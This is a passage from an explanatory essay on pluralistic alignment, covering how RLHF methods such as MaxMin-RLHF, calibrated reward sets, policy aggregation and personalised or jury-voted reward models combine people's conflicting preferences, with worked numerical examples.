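The bound gets tighter when members of a group agree. Suppose giving every member their own favourite response would yield an average utility of 0.80, and the best single lottery yields 0.75. At $\beta = 5$, with unlimited data, the policy then yields at least 0.67, a distortion of about 1.11. If all the members share a favourite response, and the limit on drift allows the policy to give it every time, the distortion approaches 1.

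As with the bound for the whole population, all utilities must lie between 0 and 1 and everyone must have the same noise scale. Comparing groups by distortion, the ratio of the best possible utility to the utility achieved, doesn't require a common unit of utility across groups, but it does require a zero point for each group. Suppose one group gets 0.40 out of a possible 0.50 and another gets 0.60 out of 0.72. Their distortions are 1.25 and 1.20. Adding 0.2 to all of the first group's utilities lowers its distortion to 1.17 and makes the second group the worst-served, even though nobody's choices have changed.

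For the main test, Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The test had six groups: everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with limited coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. They generated one comparison from each training participant's ratings and measured the result with other participants' ratings. *Worst-group distortion* is the highest distortion of any group.

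| Method | Coffee, worst-group distortion | Chatbot answers, worst-group distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Choosing coffees at random served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised the average over everyone by moving towards coffees that several groups disliked. Random choice did much worse on the chatbot answers, six replies to a question about why the sky is blue, partly because two of the replies were wrong. The ratings of those replies came from Claude Haiku 4.5 playing sixteen characters, so they are weak evidence about real people.

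In these tests, the simulated participants always chose the option they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, where the theory gives no bound. With noisy choices at $\beta = 4$, the coffee figures were 1.09 and 1.27, well under the theoretical limit of 2.07. The researchers also treated rating steps as equal and comparable between people, and set the lowest rating to zero. The improvement over Nash learning seems solid under those assumptions, but much of it comes from the method being allowed to serve different people differently. Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't show their method beats others that use group membership.

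Brodkey and colleagues contrast this approach with a method by Ramesh and colleagues that minimises the largest training loss of any group. The loss depends only on predicted choices, so the arbitrary constant in a group's rewards can't affect it. But it measures how predictable a group's choices are rather than how well off the group is. A group that chooses at random has a loss of at least 0.69 per comparison under any policy, while one that follows a clear preference 95% of the time can have a loss as low as 0.20. The method could therefore focus on the random group with no benefit. Brodkey and colleagues also describe a proposal by Latham and Moharrami to guarantee protected groups a minimum welfare. This guarantee also requires rewards to have a meaningful zero, since adding a large enough constant to a group's rewards would satisfy any minimum.

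### Who defines the groups

In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer chooses the number of groups. With one group, the method is the same as standard training, and if every annotator is a separate group, it protects the least satisfied individual. Park and colleagues analyse how using more groups fits people's preferences more closely but leaves less data for each reward model. In their test of personalised reward models, five annotators supplied 5,373 comparisons each, far more than most users would give.

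The rule also ignores a group's size. A group with 1% of users counts as much as one with 99%, so a few people with unusual preferences can determine the policy if the algorithm puts them in a group of their own. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead aims for a policy that reflects opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

A group's reward model pools its members' choices in the standard way, so a minority within the group can lose out, just as a minority of the population can when one model pools everyone's choices. Suppose all ten members of group 1 have a utility of 4 for response A and 3 for response B. In group 2, nine members have a utility of 5 for A and one has 0, while all ten have 3 for B. Average utility for A is 4 in group 1 and 4.5 in group 2, and for B it is 3 in both, so the rule picks A. If the member with a utility of 0 for A formed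 a third group, the rule would pick B.

Brodkey and colleagues require groups that the developer can observe both during training and when the chatbot answers. For the coffee test, they chose groups by judgement after examining a separate sample of the ratings, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the population's. They left participants who didn't state their age or gender out of the groups based on that information. A user who keeps such information private would likewise get only the guarantees for the groups the developer can see they belong to.

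Protecting several overlapping groups doesn't protect everyone equally either. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of user, who all want the same response. One group contains the first two kinds and another contains the last two. If the policy serves only the second kind well, each group gets half of what it could have had, because those users count towards both groups' averages. The population as a whole gets only a third, and two thirds of users get nothing.

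## Proposals that avoid comparing people's utilities

Protecting the worst-off requires knowing who they are, and we can't learn that from people's choices. Several proposals try to avoid that question. Some give different people different responses, so nobody's preference has to outweigh anyone else's. Others produce one shared policy but use only each person's ranking of the options, which stays the same however we scale that person's utilities.

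### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways an AI system can reflect disagreement. As Freedman summarises them in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), *Overton pluralism* covers the range of reasonable viewpoints, *steerable pluralism* lets users or operators adjust the values a system expresses, and *distributional pluralism* represents how preferences are spread across the population.

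A developer who wants a model to cover the reasonable answers has to know which answers are reasonable, but not how many people hold each view or how strongly. Steering a model towards a perspective requires knowing what people with each perspective prefer and which perspective the user wants. Matching the distribution of answers in a population requires knowing the share of people who favour each answer, from a representative sample.

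Suppose that 60 out of 100 nervous speakers always prefer the warm reply and 40 always prefer the blunt one.

| Method | Warm group gets its favourite | Blunt group gets its favourite | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the warm reply | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Match the distribution | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Steer to each user's choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overton pluralism would show everybody both replies, but they would have more to read. None of these methods uses the strength of anyone's preference, but choosing between the first two rows may require knowing it. Always giving the warm reply pleases more people, while matching the distribution gives everyone some chance of getting the reply they prefer. If the 40 care more than one and a half times as much as the 60, always giving the blunt reply has a higher average utility than either of those methods.

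### Matching choice frequencies with several reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, turn the distributional idea into a training target. They replace the single reward model with a small set of them, $r_1, \dots, r_k$, whose weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ add up to one. For a prompt $x$, the share of the weight that favours response $a$ over response $b$ is

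$$\hat p(x,a,b) = \sum_{j=1}^k w_j\,\mathbf{1}[\,r_j(x,a) > r_j(x,b)\,]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the $j$-th reward model scores $a$ higher and 0 otherwise. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if this share equals the share of people who prefer $a$, for every pair. It is calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the squared difference between the two shares averages at most $\varepsilon$.

For the nervous speaker, one reward model with weight 0.6 could favour the warm reply and another with weight 0.4 the blunt one. Only the order of each model's scores matters, so multiplying them by ten or adding a constant changes nothing. The developer doesn't need to know who made which choice, because anonymous choices are enough to determine these weights, though not average utility. Distributional preference learning also represents disagreement, but it does so by giving each response a spread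 of utilities. Here, each reward model ranks all the responses and can train its own policy.

The main theorem is that about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ reward models are enough, however many people or responses there are. The proof is based on drawing $k$ people at random and giving each person's reward function equal weight, which works like an opinion poll. If a share $p$ of the population prefers $a$, the poll's squared error averages $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The same limit holds for the average over all pairs, so at least one possible draw must do that well. A typical error of 10 percentage points corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and requires 25 reward models, while an error of 5 points requires 100.

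The theorem shows that a good set exists, but a developer can't construct it this way without knowing people's reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even when there is only one prompt and every choice share is known.

A calibrated set can include a reward model that disagrees with almost everyone. Another theorem limits the total weight of such outliers and the damage from removing them, but it guarantees little when people often disagree with each other, because it defines an outlier relative to the lowest rate of disagreement any reward model could achieve. In one of the datasets, the majority's share averages 63%, so even the best reward model disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. If an outlier has to disagree at least three times as often as the best model,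 none can exist, but if twice as often is enough, the theorem allows every model in the set to be an outlier.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, fit it to the gap between the observed shares and the current mixture, then readjust all the weights. They trained eight models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. On new prompts, mixtures of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

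That baseline is easy to beat on contested pairs, since it predicts 100% when the true split is 60–40. A standard reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities could also come close to 60%. The experiment shows that a few reward models can represent disagreement, but one may be enough to predict it. With several, though, the developer can use each to train a policy with a consistent point of view. The developer can then show users answers from all the policies, pick the one that suits a particular user, or draw one at random according to the weights.

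Matching people's choices on every pair doesn't guarantee matching their favourites. In the earlier case of a blunt reply and two paraphrases of a warm one, every pair is split evenly, so any two reward models with opposite rankings and equal weights match the shares perfectly. Suppose a system picks one of the two models at random and gives its top-ranked reply. If one model ranks the blunt reply first and the other ranks it last, the system will give the blunt reply half the time. If both rank it in the middle, the system will never give it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching favourites would require choices from larger sets.

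If a 60–40 split arose because everyone slightly prefers the warm reply, a calibrated system that draws policies at random would still give 40% of users the blunt reply, which nobody prefers.

### Ranking whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) looks for a single policy for everyone. It scores a policy for each person by the fraction of all possible policies that the person finds no better than that one.

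Their setting is a system that moves between states by taking actions. They describe a policy by a list $d_\pi$ of how often it takes each action in each state. If $R_i$ lists person $i$'s reward for each of these, the person's average reward is the sum of the products, written $\langle d_\pi, R_i\rangle$. The possible lists form a geometric shape $\mathcal{O}$ with flat sides, and a policy's rank for person $i$ is a share of its volume:

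$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\,\{d \in \mathcal{O} : \langle d, R_i\rangle \le \langle d_\pi, R_i\rangle\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})}$$

Replacing $R_i$ with $10R_i + 5$ turns an average reward of 2 into 25 and one of 3 into 35. The policies stay in the same order, so the volume and the rank don't change.

A developer can use rules from voting theory to combine these ranks. Adding the ranks gives a version of Borda, while the *max-quantile* rule chooses the policy whose lowest rank is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that ranks at least as high as about 37% of possible policies for every person. For example, suppose there are three possible replies, and each of three people dislikes a different one and is indifferent between the other two. Giving each reply a third of the time beats 4/9 of the possible policies for each person, and no other policy ranks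 higher for all three.

The ranks don't require comparing people's utilities, but they require cardinal information about each person because a policy is a lottery over responses. Someone with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for three responses ranks lotteries differently from someone with utilities of 10, 1 and 0, even though both order the responses the same way. Anyone who combines the ranks also has to decide that being in the top tenth of policies counts the same for everybody. As with Borda scores, this gives people equal influence without measuring how much they have at stake.

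Measuring by volume also assumes that every point in $\mathcal{O}$ counts equally. Suppose Ines likes only reply A and Tom likes only reply B. A policy that gives A half the time ranks at 50% for both. If we add a paraphrase of B that Tom likes just as much, a policy that gives A with probability $p$ ranks at $1-(1-p)^2$ for Ines and $(1-p)^2$ for Tom. At $p = 1/2$, that is 75% for Ines and 25% for Tom. The max-quantile rule therefore lowers A's share from 50% to about 29%, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

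Uniform weighting works better for a small set of options than for free text. Most possible strings of text are gibberish, so everyone would rank almost any sensible language model above nearly all possible policies. The ranks would all be close to 100% and would barely separate the policies people disagree about. A developer could use a shortlist of responses or give more weight to policies near the reference model, but either choice would affect the result.

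The experiments used a simulated inspector who monitors five warehouses and can visit only one at a time. In one test, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers drew the scales of their rewards at random. They rescaled everyone's results to a common range, then measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The index was 0.44 for the policy with the highest total reward, 0.29 for a maximin policy and 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile. Rescaling is fair if the differences in scale mean nothing, but if they reflected real stakes, it would penalise the policy with the highest total reward for taking them into account.

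### When exaggeration pays

Rules that use the strength of preferences give people a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this with a simplified model in which every query is a choice between two responses and each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two responses' features on query $z$, and let $q_z$ be the probability that the system picks the first. The system's *impact* is the list of numbers

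$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_z\,(q_z - \tfrac12)\big]$$

Person $n$, whose feature weights are $\theta_n$, gains $\theta_n \cdot \psi$ from a system with impact $\psi$, compared with tossing a coin on every query. People's gains therefore depend on the system only through its impact. The possible impacts form a convex shape, and every impact inside it corresponds to one setting of the model's relevant parameters. Maximising total welfare means finding the impact that goes furthest in the direction of $\sum_n w_n\theta_n$, where $w_n$ is the weight the developer gives person $n$. Finding that impact requires knowing both the weights and the sizes of people's preferences.

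Other rules use only which reply each person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. If Ines prefers the warm reply by 3 points, while Tom and a third person each prefer the blunt one by 1, these rules use only the fact that one person prefers the warm reply and two prefer the blunt one.

| Rule | Everyone is honest | Tom claims 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Warm | Blunt |
| Majority vote on each query | Blunt | Blunt |
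| Random dictatorship | Warm a third of the time | Warm a third of the time |

*Random dictatorship* follows one randomly chosen person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody gains by lying under this rule, or under any rule that decides each query separately and never makes a response less likely when somebody switches their vote to it. Under these rules, an honest vote is each person's best option on every query. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that one model with random responses can reproduce everyone's expected gain under random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person.

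Standard training is closely related to picking a random annotator for each query and copying that person's choice. The fitted model has the same impact as this method if the training queries match those in use and every annotator has a fixed weight. But when choices are noisy, people can gain influence by acting as if they cared more. Tom prefers the blunt reply by 1 point, so he picks it 73% of the time, and he can raise this to 100% by always clicking it.

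The equivalence assumes that the system samples its answers from the fitted choice probabilities. Policy training usually magnifies small leads, so people may still gain by misreporting their preferences, as they can under the Borda rule.

Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, so it can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the actual loss using four sets of human choices: which patient should get a kidney, where to send donated food, which group to save in a trolley problem, and which chatbot response is better. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. The majority lead is the gap between the shares of people who favor each option in a query, averaged over queries.

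| Choices | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority lead |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

These losses can occur even when everybody cares equally. Suppose 80 people prefer one response by 1 point and 20 prefer the other by 1 point. Random dictatorship picks the minority's choice a fifth of the time and loses 40% of the possible gain, while a majority vote would lose nothing. The calculation also adds fitted scores across people, so it measures the losses using choice noise as a common unit, which random dictatorship itself doesn't need.

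On the chatbot data, random dictatorship, standard training and the policy with the highest total welfare each left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues can prevent this by maximising total welfare subject to a minimum gain over the coin toss for everyone, though this lowers average welfare somewhat. Maximising the total still requires comparing people's utilities, but checking a minimum of zero doesn't, because rescaling someone's utilities can't turn a gain into a loss.

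### The case for personalised reward models

If each user can have their own best response, nobody has to lose for somebody else to gain. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that current training serves an "average user" who may not exist. Someone whose preferences on formality, detail and style are all in the minority gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

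Gârbacea describes personalisation as helping people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off. That seems right for private matters of style, provided the system learns each user's preferences accurately. Personalised models beat others by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models.

The practical objection is that billions of users can't each have a separately trained model or label thousands of responses. One answer is to learn a small number of shared reward functions and represent each user by a list of weights on them. Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights. Another answer is to train a small add-on to a shared model for each user, and Gârbacea points to a system that serves thousands of these add-ons on one graphics processor. These methods make the practical objection much weaker, although they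 work less well for people whose tastes don't fit the shared functions.

Manipulation is a harder objection to answer, because a system that learns what a person likes may also learn which arguments and emotional appeals work on them. Gârbacea replies that making everyone use a system built for the majority is manipulation too, "operating through homogenization". But the two risks aren't equivalent, because giving everybody the same bland answer doesn't exploit any particular person's weaknesses. Gârbacea also accepts that personalisation could trap people in their current views and reveal sensitive facts about them, such as their health or politics.

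Critics also worry that nobody could audit billions of differently behaving systems. Gârbacea therefore proposes *bounded personalisation*. Users could freely adjust tone, format and technical level, while value-laden topics would need safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others would stay the same for everyone. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of reward models to full personalisation, partly because they too worry about echo chambers.

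### Where comparisons return

Even a fully personalised system needs a default for people it knows nothing about, because asking users for their preferences first only helps those who answer. The developer could choose the default that most users would keep, which counts everyone equally however much they have at stake. But if a few new users are in distress and a breezy default would hurt them badly, the developer may want to give that harm more weight.

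Limits that apply to everyone require similar judgments. A strict rule on discussing drug doses keeps some useful answers from nurses but may protect people at risk of an overdose. Deciding how strict to be means weighing the nurses' inconvenience against the danger to those people. Gârbacea recommends setting such limits through open deliberation that people can contest. This could make the decision more legitimate, but the participants would still have to weigh the losses. A rough comparison may be enough when one loss is clearly much larger, as in Sen's example of Nero.

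Many outputs also affect people other than the user. A landlord may want to send a tenant a threatening letter, while the tenant would prefer a polite one. A kidney can go to only one patient, so a system can't give each member of the public the allocation they favour. Personalised reward models can represent these conflicts in more detail, but they don't resolve them.

Finally, developers have limited data, computing power and staff. When they fit shared reward functions by minimising total error over all comparisons, common tastes and prolific annotators most influence what the functions can express. One additional function might slightly improve answers for a million users, while a different one might greatly improve them for a thousand. A developer who has the resources for only one must compare the gains or use a rule that ignores them, such as spending equally on each group.

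### A vote among personalised reward models

When people have to share one answer, Freedman proposes choosing it by a vote among their personalised reward models. The developer first learns a set of shared reward functions and each annotator's weights on them. For a given question, a language model writes several candidate responses, a "jury" of personalised reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer can estimate weights for new annotators and add them to the jury without relearning the shared functions.

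Multiplying all of a juror's weights by a positive number does not change that juror's ranking, so the vote requires no common unit. The vote also counts a juror with much at stake the same as one who barely cares.

Freedman mainly uses *instant-runoff voting*, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes. Adding a near-copy of a response shouldn't change the outcome under this rule, which is useful because language models often produce clusters of similar answers. Like any rule based only on rankings, it still violates one of Arrow's conditions.

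Freedman demonstrated the method with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman chose the typical weights on six moral values for each century, so the results illustrate the method but don't show what real people would choose. Juries of 30 voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. The four rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jurors came from all three.

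On the other two, instant-runoff voting and a simple count of first places most often chose the response favoured by the 16th-century jury, while Borda and Copeland most often chose the one favoured by the 20th-century jury. The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the most frequent instant-runoff winner won in only 41% of 200 randomly drawn mixed juries.
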